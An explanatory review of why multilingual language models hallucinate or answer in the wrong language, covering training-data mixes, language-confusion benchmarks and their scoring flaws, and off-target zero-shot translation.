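# Hallucination and wrong-language answers in multilingual language models

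## What does it mean for a multilingual model to fail outside its training data?

A multilingual language model is a computer program that reads and writes text in many languages. Its training text is very large and usually contains far more English than any other language. People still use these models in hundreds of languages, and two kinds of error recur. One is answering in the wrong language. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, questions in Korean, and it answered in English. The other is getting a fact wrong in one language that the model gets right in another. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 for the capital of Canada, and it answered correctly in English but said Toronto in Chinese.

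Hallucinations and wrong-language answers may well occur because the request lies outside the model's training data and what the model learned there doesn't carry over. But a model can produce exactly the same wrong answers for other reasons, some of them mundane. Telling these reasons apart requires a rough idea of how developers build the models and what text they train them on.

### From raw text to an assistant

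Language models work on tokens: whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. BLOOM, an open multilingual model from a research collaboration called BigScience, has 250,680 of them, according to *BLOOM+1* (2022), a study that added new languages to it. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary (the token's logit), converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token:

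p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model of the same name, uses the standard term for predicting each token from the ones before it, autoregressive language modelling. This process has no setting for language. A model continues in Korean only because Korean tokens are the most probable ones after Korean text.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. BLOOM's pretraining covered around 350 billion tokens. A model at this stage is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering requests, and it may respond to a question by writing another question.

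Instruction tuning addresses this by training the pretrained model on examples of requests and good answers. Preference tuning often follows. People compare several answers to one prompt and choose the best. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its model, describes both steps. For safety training, the developers gathered only a few thousand written demonstrations before switching entirely to preferences, and a set that small can hardly cover many languages well.

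Developers count on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model uses in one language what it learned in another. If someone tunes a model to summarise English articles and it then summarises Korean ones, the ability has transferred. The Korean summaries are a zero-shot result, meaning the model had no training examples of the language, language pair or task under test.

### What the models have read

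A language is high-resource if plenty of training text is available and low-resource if little is. There is no agreed cutoff between the two. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model of that name, treats 20 languages other than English as high-resource. The list includes Standard Arabic but not Korean, although FineWeb-2, the relevant web collection, has slightly more Korean documents (58.2 million) than Arabic ones (57.8 million).

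The amount of text available in a language doesn't determine whether a given model was trained on it. German is the third-largest language in FineWeb-2, yet *BLOOM+1* lists it among the languages that BLOOM does not support, together with Russian, Turkish, Greek, Thai and Korean. BLOOM's training text does include Kikuyu, though less than half a megabyte of it.

The makers of Llama 2 and BLOOM published what they used:

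| Language | Llama 2 (% of text) | BLOOM (% of text, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70 | 30 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 16 |
| French | 0.16 | 13 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 11 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08 | 2.7 |
| German | 0.17 | none listed |
| Korean | 0.06 | none listed |

Wang and colleagues put BLOOM's English share at 31.3%, but the sizes in BLOOM's own paper, 485 gigabytes of English out of 1.61 terabytes, come to about 30%. The two columns also use slightly different measures, since Meta appears to have counted documents and BigScience counted bytes, but this difference is too small to explain the contrast. Llama 2's training data contained roughly 1,500 English documents for every Korean one. Some more Korean may be in the 8.38% that Meta's language detector could not identify, a category that includes program code.

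These shares are a rough guide to performance. *Prompting Multilingual Large Language Models to Generate Code-Mixed Texts* (2023) tested BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, on writing text that mixes languages the way bilingual speakers do. BLOOMZ did much better with Tamil, which makes up 0.2% of BLOOM's training text, than with Chinese, which makes up 16.2%.

Llama 2 is long out of date as a product. Researchers keep returning to it partly because so few developers have published comparable figures. OpenAI did for GPT-3 (92.65% English), but *All Languages Matter* (2023) found no public figures for ChatGPT, and *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found none for GPT-4 or for the models of the French company Mistral. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 items of disclosure, one of them the language composition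 of the training text. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. (The index changed many of its items in between, so part of the fall may come from the new yardstick.)

A language's share of the web also doesn't reliably indicate its share of a model's training data. English makes up about 40% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, but 90% of Llama 2's training data. *MEXA* (2024) points out that developers can deliberately change the mix, for instance by including less text from languages with non-Latin scripts.

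When developers don't publish the mix of languages in a model's training data, outsiders have to estimate it. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had open models write 100,000 passages each, given only the marker for the beginning of a text, and ran a language detector over the results. They assumed that a model prompted this way produces languages in roughly the same proportions as its training data. For two sizes of Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the published one at 0.77 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation dropped to about 0.6 for fine-tuned versions, which makes the method less reliable for the only kind of model most commercial developers offer.

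When a study describes a prompt as outside a commercial model's training distribution, that is usually an educated guess. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) estimates the mix of text used to build a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers build one by repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often, so the order of the merges reflects the text they used. But the model itself may be trained on a different mix. For the 27,744 merges that Meta added for Llama 3, the method estimated 48.5% non-English text, whereas Meta reported only that non-English text made up more than 5% of the model's training data.

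### Hallucination, language confusion and code-switching

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, define hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. One of their examples is a Chinese sentence that means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". A translation saying that Jerry didn't go to the bookstore contradicts the source, while one saying that Michael happily went there with his friend adds details that the source neither supports nor rules out. Those details may still be true, which is why Ji and colleagues distinguish faithfulness (agreement with the source) from factuality (agreement with the world). A question about Canada's capital comes with no source text, so the answer can be judged only on factuality. In multilingual work, "hallucination" has to cover both fluent text that is false and fluent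 text that the given source does not support.

Marchisio and colleagues use the term "language confusion" for output in a language that the user did not ask for and the context does not call for. It can affect the whole answer, a line or a single word. Language confusion is separate from factual error. An English answer to a Korean question may be entirely accurate, while the Toronto answer was false but in the right language.

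They reserve the term for errors. Bilingual people naturally switch between languages, which linguists call code-switching, and a Japanese writer who uses the English abbreviation "AI" in a Japanese sentence has made no mistake. A program that searches for foreign words can't easily tell such uses from errors. Marchisio and colleagues removed capitalised words from their detector's list of English words because these are often names or acronyms, accepting that it would miss some real errors.

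### What can be new about a request

"Outside the training data" can mean at least three things. The language may be absent from the data, as Korean is from BLOOM's. Llama 2 is a milder case, because Korean makes up 0.06% of its training data.

A model can also fail when the language is familiar but the task or subject is not. Takase and Honda tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in Japanese. It scored 76.0 on school mathematics problems and 26.8 on questions that require knowledge of Japan. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the model can solve word problems in Japanese, so the language itself is probably not why it scored poorly on the second test.

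The remaining possibility is a new combination, where the training data included both the task and the language, but seldom or never together. The Qwen model scored 87.2 on mathematics problems in English and 56.8 on the same problems in Swahili. Part of the difficulty may be in writing the language rather than understanding it. *Getting More from Less* (2024) treats producing text in a language as a separate challenge from solving problems posed in it, and for that reason its experiments mostly let models answer in English. The term "failed generalisation" best fits new combinations, because researchers can show that the training data included both the task and the language.

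### The generalisation claim and its rivals

To say that a multilingual model fails outside its training data is to claim that it has an ability in one setting but fails to carry it to another. Establishing this requires evidence that the model has the ability, such as a correct answer in English, and that the change of setting caused the failure, so a single wrong answer is not enough. There are five other possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

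Faulty measurement is the easiest explanation to check. Many studies mark an answer by its first token alone. When Wang and colleagues asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on, it answered South America. The correct answer, Antarctica, starts with the same token in Chinese, so first-token marking would have counted the wrong answer as correct. Language detectors can also make mistakes, and Marchisio and colleagues apply theirs only to stretches of more than four words because it is less precise on shorter ones. Takase and Honda add that many multilingual tests are translated from English and that a widely used one contains questions on US history and US law, so a low score in Chinese may partly reflect the subject matter. Fluent speakers can catch most of these problems by reading the questions and answers.

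Another possibility is that sampling picked a poor token. Systems commonly draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature, T, controls how often they draw less likely tokens. The system divides each logit z by T before converting it to a probability, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose a Korean token's logit is one point higher than an English token's and there are no other candidates. The English token comes up 27% of the time at T = 1, but only about 3% of the time at T = 0.3, the setting that Marchisio and colleagues used. Errors are more likely in long answers. If each token carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of error, nearly one in ten answers of 100 tokens would contain an error. The remedy is to ask the question many times or make the system take the most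 likely token at every step, and an error that persists was not due to chance.

Some systems search for documents before they answer, and the search may find the wrong one. If a Chinese page gives Toronto as Canada's capital and the model repeats it, the answer is wrong even though it matches its source. Turning the search off, or giving the model a correct document, shows whether the error came from the search or the model. The Llama 2 cases involved no search tool, so a bad search result can't explain them.

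Training may also have rewarded the behaviour. Ji and colleagues trace much hallucination to training pairs in which the reference answer contains details missing from the source, which in effect teach a model to add unsupported details. Wrong-language answers may have a similar cause. *Llama 2* reports that Meta's testers attacked the model with prompts in various languages but targeted its output in English, and that the developers used data from these exercises for further tuning. This may have taught the model to answer foreign-language prompts in English. If so, the problem would be closer to overgeneralising than to failing to generalise. Researchers could test this by comparing the model before and after tuning, or by tuning it again on different examples to see whether the behaviour goes away.

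Missing knowledge is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out from a model's outputs. Takase and Honda compared Llama 3.1 8B with Swallow, a version pretrained further with Japanese text. The score rose from 30.7 to 58.3 on one set of questions about Japan, but only from 53.2 to 60.0 on translated mathematics problems. This is what we would expect if the original model had never learned many of the facts. But the extra Japanese text might also have helped the model recall, in Japanese, facts it already knew, and the scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

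A model processes text through a stack of layers. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's final conversion into words to the numbers in a middle layer, to show which word ranks highest there. Wang and colleagues used it on the Chinese question about Canada and found "Ottawa", in English, before the model wrote Toronto, so ignorance is no longer a good explanation for that question. When the lens doesn't reveal the answer, the knowledge may be absent, or it may be present in a form the lens cannot convert into words. Wang and colleagues found BLOOM's middle layers harder to interpret than Llama 2's.

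## How often do models answer in the wrong language?

To measure how often models answer in the wrong language, Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark, which has 7,100 prompts covering 15 languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one language and expects an answer in the same one. In the other 4,500, called cross-lingual, the user writes in English and asks for an answer in another language, often with a short sentence such as "Reply in Turkish".

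The results date from 2024, and newer models have replaced all the ones tested. The scoring rules still matter because later studies adopted some and rejected others, which is partly why their figures differ.

### How the benchmark scores an answer

The language detector fastText labels the language of each line of an answer, and a separate check looks for stray words. In Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian answers, this check looks for English dictionary words. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from other scripts, such as a Chinese character in the middle of a Spanish word. An answer fails if it has even one line in the wrong language or one stray word. Marchisio and colleagues chose this strict rule because a single slip can make an answer jarring or hard to follow.

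Suppose a model gives N answers and L of them contain at least one line in the wrong language. Of the remaining N − L answers, W contain a stray word. The benchmark reports a line-level pass rate (LPR), a word-level pass rate (WPR) and the harmonic mean of the two (LCPR):

LPR = (N − L) / N

WPR = (N − L − W) / (N − L)

LCPR = 2 · LPR · WPR / (LPR + WPR)

The word-level rate covers only answers that passed the line check, so a model that usually answers in the wrong language can still score 100%. Marchisio and colleagues give the example of a model that receives 100 Arabic prompts and answers 99 of them in English. Its LPR is 1%. The one Arabic answer contains no English words, so the model's WPR is 100%. The ordinary average of the two rates is about 50%, but their harmonic mean is only about 2% (2 · 1 · 100 / 101) because it stays close to the lower value.

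Llama 2 came very close to this in practice. In Arabic, its largest instruction-tuned version had an LPR of 0.3%, a WPR of 100% and an LCPR of 0.7%. In Korean, every answer failed the line check, so the word check had nothing to measure, but the published table still lists the WPR as 100%. A word-level rate therefore means little without the line-level rate.

### What the 2024 results showed

The table gives line-level pass rates, in percent, for some of the models:

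| Model | Monolingual, all languages | Monolingual, Korean | Cross-lingual, all prompts | Cross-lingual, complex prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 0.0 | 38.4 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 100.0 | 81.4 | 67.7 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 50.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 39.0 |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 89.6 |
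| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 82.1 |

Llama 2's average hides large differences between languages. It passed on 95.7% of Spanish prompts, 59.0% of German ones and none of the Korean ones. Ignorance of Korean probably doesn't explain the failures, since the same model stayed in Korean on every prompt before instruction tuning. Llama 3 did no better overall, but Llama 3.1 passed 99.0%, so a developer could evidently fix the monolingual failure.

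The better models' monolingual scores are too close to rank. Korean had only 100 monolingual prompts, so one answer changes a model's Korean score by one percentage point. Cohere, which makes the Command models, employed all the benchmark's authors. This is a potential conflict of interest when a Command model comes first, although OpenAI's models scored about as well.

The models differed much more on cross-lingual prompts than on monolingual ones. Llama 3.1 passed on every Korean prompt when the user wrote in Korean, but on only 51.5% when an English prompt requested Korean. The English prompts required the model to follow an instruction to switch languages, rather than continue in the user's language as it could with the Korean prompts.

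The strict rule also doesn't show how much of a failed answer was in the wrong language. In the cross-lingual setting, 30.3% of Llama 3's answers passed, but 53.4% of its lines were in the right language, so many of the failed answers must have been only partly in the wrong language. In the monolingual setting, the figures were 46.0% and 47.3%, so most of the failed answers were entirely in the wrong language.

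### Which requests cause the most trouble

Most prompts in the benchmark are a sentence or two long. Marchisio and colleagues also hired annotators to write harder ones, with a median length of 159 words. In one, the model must list the statistical techniques in a supplied passage, write five fill-in-the-blank questions and summarise the passage in 100 words, all in Turkish. GPT-4o's pass rate was above 97% on both sets of simpler cross-lingual prompts and 82.1% on the harder ones.

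Such prompts are both longer and more complicated. To separate the two, Marchisio and colleagues sorted the complex prompts by length into three equal groups:

| Length of prompt | Command R | Command R+ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (21–65 words) | 42.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Medium (68–224 words) | 28.1 | 74.8 | 72.9 |
| Long (227–2,971 words) | 38.0 | 79.8 | 71.8 |

The researchers saw no clear pattern by prompt length and concluded that complexity, not length, causes the failures. The short group supports this conclusion, since Command R passed on only 42.7% of these complex prompts, compared with 75.6% in one of the simpler sets, where the median prompt was 15 words long. But GPT-4's pass rate was more than 17 points lower on the long group than on the short group, so length may well have hurt that model too.

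Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Easily Confused*, reanalysed the benchmark and found more confusion in the sets with longer prompts. In the monolingual part, confusion rose with median prompt length across all four sets, from 9 words to 19. This is weaker evidence than the split into thirds, because the sets also differ in who wrote the prompts and whether they are translations. Overall, complexity appears to matter by itself, but nobody has ruled out an additional effect of length.

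The position of the language instruction also mattered, at least for weaker models. Command R passed on 86.7% of prompts that opened with a separate instruction such as "Reply in French" and on 85.1% of those that ended with one. When the instruction was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean", the rate was 69.0%. Putting one worked example before the request raised this to 80.6%. GPT-4's pass rate varied little, at 93.0% with the instruction at the start, 95.0% at the end and 91.7% inside the request.

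### Stray characters in newer models

By 2025 whole answers in the wrong language had become rare enough in ordinary use that researchers began to count single characters. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, had models translate English sentences into languages with their own scripts, including Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. They kept only sentences whose reference translation contains no Latin letters, and called the resulting test FLORES-NO-LATIN. Any Latin letter in a model's translation then counts as an error, and so does any Chinese or Japanese character. They tested 14 commercial models, including these:

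| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese characters (%) | Answers with stray Latin letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.67 | 1.06 |
| Grok-4 | 0.18 | 1.21 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 2.27 | 5.07 |

Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, and Alibaba's Qwen models had the highest rates of stray Latin letters, so favouritism is not a concern here. Newer or larger models didn't always have fewer stray characters. DeepSeek v3.1 had more of both kinds than the March 2025 version. GPT-5-Chat put Chinese or Japanese characters into 0.57% of its answers, compared with 0.04% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-Chat also had the lowest translation score of all 14 models, below even GPT-5-nano's, which suggests something about that run was unusual.

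These rates are not comparable with the benchmark's pass rates. The test covers a single task and a handful of languages, and it states the wanted language clearly. It also can't detect a mix-up between languages that share an alphabet, such as English words in a Spanish sentence. It does show that the leading models of 2025 still occasionally used the wrong language even when the request specified the right one.

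### Prompts in two languages

People who speak two languages often use both in one message without saying which one they want the answer in. Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OLA*, found that users named the answer language in only 45 of 335 real Korean–English conversations with chatbots. Their benchmark tests whether models infer the same answer language as a bilingual reader would.

The simpler half uses sentences with the grammar of one language and a few nouns from the other. An example is an English question about why people do warm-up sets before exercise, with "warm-up set" and "exercise" in Korean. The expected answer is in the language that supplies the grammar, which linguists call the matrix language. Oh and colleagues had six annotators check the prompts and kept those on which at least two agreed. For over 92% of the prompts, annotators considered an answer in the wrong language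 more than a trivial nuisance.

Oh and colleagues tested models on prompts that mixed two languages. When the grammar was Korean and the nouns were English, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered in Korean every time. When the grammar was English and the nouns were Korean, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 22% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24% (another table in the paper gives 20% and 22%). Three open models answered in English between 52% and 75% of the time. With Chinese nouns in English sentences, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. With Indonesian nouns the rate was 16.9%, even though Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't be the whole reason. Native speakers did not fully check the Chinese and Indonesian prompts.

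Unlike Llama 2, which fell back on English, the newer models switched from English to the other language as soon as a few words of it appeared. Their choice of language depended on superficial features of the prompt. They were more likely to answer in Korean when the prompt had a higher proportion of Korean characters or ended with a Korean word, whatever that word's role in the sentence.

All five models scored almost perfectly when the prompt named the expected language, so the difficulty was in deciding which language to use. Explaining the rule in general terms was much less reliable. An instruction to answer in the matrix language raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 22% to 96.5%, but GPT-5.1 reached only 41.5%, and adding four examples lowered its score to 16.7%. Qwen 2.5 fell from 75.2% to 26.0% with the instruction and to 2.7% with the examples.

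In the harder half of the benchmark, the instruction is in one language and the text it refers to is in the other. The right language for the response depends on the task and can't be determined by counting the characters in each language. A Korean speaker who pastes in an English article and asks for a summary probably wants it in Korean, while someone who pastes in an English draft and asks for corrections wants them in English. Average pass rates ranged from 57.9% to 68.0% across models.

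Oh and colleagues then trained one of the open models, OLMo 3.1, on 1,079 pairs of answers, each with one in the matrix language and one in the wrong language. On English sentences with Korean nouns, its score rose from 57.4% to 66.3%. Some of the improvement carried over to English sentences with Chinese nouns, which the training had not included, and the score there rose from 32.5% to 49.1%. But the score fell by about four points on one type of harder prompt, and the model still answered a third of the original English prompts in the wrong language.

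Even when the models correctly answered in Korean, they sometimes mixed in unrelated languages. Averaged over the models, 5.4% of these answers contained sentence-level intrusions from an unrelated language, and 2.5% contained single stray characters. In one answer, OLMo 3.1 began the word for colonialism in Russian letters and continued it in Korean ones. Nothing in the prompt called for Russian, so misreading what the user wanted doesn't explain this error.

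### Changing language between turns

Earlier messages in a conversation can also influence which language a model answers in. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Chen and Sotnikova (2026) translated 182 conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and had the user change language partway through. When the user switched from English to another language, the five models they tested answered in the new language in 89% to 99% of cases.

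When the user went back to English, GPT-5 also switched more than 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time and otherwise kept to the earlier language of the conversation. The models solved the tasks about equally well whichever language they used, and a simple system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) did little to change which language they chose.

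The models that kept answering in the conversation's earlier language may not have made a mistake. A Spanish speaker who pastes an English question into a Spanish conversation may well want a Spanish answer. A benchmark that expects replies in the language of the latest message would still record a failure rate above 92%. Before calling this language confusion, researchers would need to find out what users want in these conversations, as Oh and colleagues tried to do for sentences that mix languages.

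### Documents in another language

Systems that search for documents before answering (retrieval-augmented generation) often find English ones because so much of the available text is in English. Li, Xu and Xie (2025), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how this affects the answer. They translated three sets of questions, and the documents needed to answer them, into English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. The prompt told the model to answer in a target language, and the question, instructions and four worked examples were all in that language, so only the language of the documents varied.

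When the documents were in Chinese, 92.0% of answers to Chinese questions were in Chinese, compared with 68.4% when the documents were in English. The researchers supplied the right documents themselves, so poor retrieval can't explain the difference. It was also clear which language the user wanted. Answers in the wrong language were mostly in English, even when the documents were in Arabic or Russian, so the models were not just copying the documents' language.

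With Russian as the target language, the worked examples nearly doubled the answers' word overlap with the reference, from 0.193 to 0.373, but reduced the share of answers in Russian from 99.1% to 89.5%.

Li and colleagues argue that the models understood the documents and switched to the wrong language only while writing. They translated the wrong-language answers into the target language and compared them with the reference again. For Chinese questions with English documents, Llama 3 8B's overlap score rose from 0.182 to 0.263, so some answers had been correct apart from their language. When GPT-4o judged that model's answers regardless of language, it accepted 54.7%. Without the corresponding figure for Chinese documents, we can't tell whether the English documents also made the questions harder to answer.

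Much of the effect comes from names. In a sample the researchers sorted, between 55% and 74% of the wrong-language answers on average differed from the reference mainly in how they wrote a name. Many readers would accept an answer that leaves an American magazine's title in English, which is a much smaller problem than a paragraph of English. The experiment also used only two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both from 2024. The direction of the effect is believable, but 68.4% is not an estimate for current systems.

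### Long tasks and rarer languages

An agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, may read files in three languages and write a report in a fourth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 office tasks of this kind in ten languages for *PolyWorkBench* and tested models from 2026 on them. Each task has a list of weighted checks on the finished files, and the score is the total weight of the checks passed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 0.923, when it ran in Claude Code, a program that gives the model tools and manages its steps. It scored 0.698 in Codex, a rival program, where GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 0.887.

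These scores measure whether the agent completed the task. A report in the wrong language could fail a check, but so could a wrong total or a missing column, so a score of 0.923 doesn't mean a wrong-language rate of 7.7%. The headline scores also come from each model's best run. *PolyWorkBench* does show that the surrounding program can change a model's score on multilingual work by more than 0.2, so a low wrong-language rate for a model on its own might not hold once a company builds it into a product.

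For languages that barely appear in training data, the evidence is thin. None of the rates above measures how often a model fails to answer in a language as rare in training text as Kikuyu. The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 widely used languages, and *PolyWorkBench* has a single task involving Arabic. MultiQ, a 2024 study by Holtermann and colleagues, is also relevant. According to Marchisio and colleagues, it analyzes which languages appear when a model, usually a smaller one, gives a whole answer in the wrong language.

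Automatic scoring is also harder here. The language detector FastText recognises 176 languages, but Lingua, which Chen and colleagues preferred for its accuracy, recognises only 75. If a detector doesn't cover a language, it may mistake a correct answer in that language for one in a related language, and the model will appear to have failed.

### What the detectors miss and wrongly flag

Confusion between similar languages probably distorts some results even for the benchmark's 15 languages. Indonesian scored lowest in the monolingual setting for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, at 94% to 96%. It closely resembles Malay, so some of those failures may be Indonesian answers that the detector labelled as Malay. Someone who reads Indonesian would have to check the answers to find out.

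The benchmark also misses some errors. It leaves out short lines and capitalised English words, so a Korean answer with the English heading "Key Benefits" could still pass. An English word in a German sentence also passes the word check, because both languages use the Latin alphabet. In an Arabic answer, the same check detects only English words, so a stray Chinese character passes unless it changes the language label of the whole line. FLORES-NO-LATIN would catch that character.

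False alarms come mainly from technical terms, names and requests that need two languages. A Chinese answer about programming will naturally contain the word "Python", and an explanation of a French phrase has to quote it. Marchisio and colleagues removed many such prompts by hand, along with requests for code, equations and lists. Zhang and colleagues decided against using the benchmark because they found that some of these prompts remained and that the detector made mistakes. Their own rule can also raise false alarms. If a reference translation spells a foreign name in Hebrew letters, the test would count a good translation that leaves the name in Latin letters as an error.

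Researchers don't always agree on what counts as foreign text. Zhang and colleagues treat any Chinese character in a Korean translation as a mistake, but Oh and colleagues don't count Chinese characters as stray text because Korean writers sometimes use them. Oh and colleagues also score a whole answer by the language of most of its sentences. An answer with one English sentence among ten Korean ones therefore passes in *OLA* but can fail in the Language Confusion Benchmark.

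Chen and colleagues tried to replace pass-or-fail scoring with a graded measure. If p is the share of the output in a given language, their measure is

H = − Σ (1 − p) log p − Σ p log p

where the first sum runs over the expected languages and the second over all the others. Output that is 80% German and 20% Spanish, when the user wanted German, scores about 0.37 with natural logarithms, and output entirely in German scores 0. The formula breaks down when the answer contains no German at all, because p is then 0 and log p has no finite value. Leaving absent languages out of the sum avoids this, but an answer entirely in English would then score 0, as if nothing were wrong. Across models and languages the measure still tracks the line-level pass rate closely (a correlation of −0.83).

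Short outputs also make models look better. Marchisio and colleagues stopped every answer at 100 tokens, so they missed any later switch to another language. Because each model has its own tokenizer, 100 tokens can be a full paragraph from one model and a few sentences from another, and the shorter text has fewer chances to go wrong. FLORES-NO-LATIN has the same limitation, since each item is a single sentence. GPT-5-Chat's rate of stray Latin letters was 0.67%. If that rate applied independently to every sentence, about one in eight 20-sentence answers would contain an error.

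## Why does training a task in one language pull other languages towards it?

On the Language Confusion Benchmark, Llama 2 answered Korean prompts in Korean before instruction tuning but not afterwards. The usual explanation is that the tuning examples were mostly in English.

Suppose a developer tunes a multilingual model to summarise articles, and every article and summary in the examples is in English. Training adjusts the model to lower its loss, which for one example is

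loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the article and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the summary. "Summarise in the language of the article" and "summarise in English" fit the examples equally well, so the loss gives the model no reason to learn one habit rather than the other. Training also makes English words more probable, and since probabilities add up to one, words in other languages can become less probable. The difference between the two habits shows only when someone supplies a Korean article.

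Tuning can make a model answer in English instead of Korean even if the model hasn't lost any of its Korean. Suppose that before tuning, it starts a Korean summary with a Korean word 99% of the time and an English word 1% of the time. If tuning multiplies the odds of English by 1,000, the model will start in English 91% of the time, even if its ranking of the Korean words hasn't changed. The rest of the summary will probably be in English too, because models tend to continue in the language of the text so far.

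### Translating between languages never paired in training

Machine translation researchers knew about this problem long before chatbots became common. Many translation systems learn only from sentence pairs with English on one side. Such a system has trained on French input and German output, but never on a French sentence paired with its German translation. If a user asks it to translate French into German and it writes English instead, the error is called an off-target translation.

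Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, trained a system on 55 million sentence pairs covering 100 languages, always with English on one side. A marker before each source sentence specified the language to translate into. They tested the system on translation between Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Russian, and only 36% of the translations were in the requested language. One French sentence that should have been translated into German came out as "Les Member States have been consultedés and have approved this proposal."

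For comparison, they translated in two steps through English, using a separate model for each language pair. The output was in the right language 85% of the time. A model trained only to translate English into German is unlikely to produce any other language, so many of the remaining 15% are probably due to language detector errors or faults in the data.

Training the 100-language system on the missing language pairs helped much more than enlarging it. A deeper version with extra weights for each target language wrote in the requested language only 51% of the time, while the basic system did so 86% of the time after training on the missing pairs. To create these pairs, the researchers took the German half of an English–German pair, had the system translate it into a random language such as French, and trained the system to turn that French back into the original German. The system therefore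 learned to produce genuine German even when the French was poor. The basic system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 4.0 to 10.1, though translation to and from English got worse by roughly half a point. Since the model's size and design stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the missing pairs caused most of the failures.

It doesn't explain why the system so often produced English. For *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a system on English and ten other languages, then tested all 90 translation directions between those ten. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language. Of these, 77% were in English and another 15% copied the input.

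Chen, Ma and colleagues' system had an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which turns the numbers into a translation. They gave the encoder the same French sentences with requests for different languages. For most of the requested languages, the encoder's output looked much like its output when the request was for English. The decoder therefore had little indication that the user wanted German, for example, and in training it had produced English far more often than any other language. The researchers judged the similarity from a two-dimensional plot of much more complex data, so the evidence for it is only suggestive.

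A shortage of training data explains some of the errors. Between two low-resource languages, 50% of translations were off-target. But the rate between two high-resource languages was 27%, higher than the 21% to 23% for directions that combined a high-resource and a low-resource language. Chen, Ma and colleagues suspected that the high-resource languages shared too many tokens. They measured the difference between languages A and B with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

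D(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log (A(x) / B(x))

Here A(x) and B(x) are the shares of token x in each language's text. The result is 0 if the two languages use every token equally often, and it grows as their token frequencies diverge. In a further experiment with equal amounts of data for each direction, the off-target rate had an average correlation of −0.77 with this measure, so off-target rates tended to be higher for languages with similar vocabularies.

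Giving each language its own tokens in the decoder cut the off-target rate from 29% to 5%, but it also enlarged the model from 308 million to 515 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Splitting only the most heavily shared tokens added fewer parameters and cut the rate to 8%.

When the researchers separated the encoder's tokens as well, the rate rose to 84%. They think the model then learned to choose the output language from the input language and ignore the marker. Every French sentence in the training data had an English translation, so the rule "French in, English out" fits all the examples. Training a summariser only on English creates the same ambiguity.

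Bad data is a rival explanation. If an English sentence in the training set is labelled as German, training rewards the model for writing English when the user wants German. *LCS* (2024) lists noisy data among the causes that earlier researchers proposed, together with accidental associations between languages. *Understanding and Mitigating the Uncertainty in Zero-Shot Translation* (2022) improved results by cleaning the data and by blocking words from unwanted languages. But noise can't be the full explanation, because Zhang, Williams and colleagues raised accuracy from 36% to 86% without cleaning any data.

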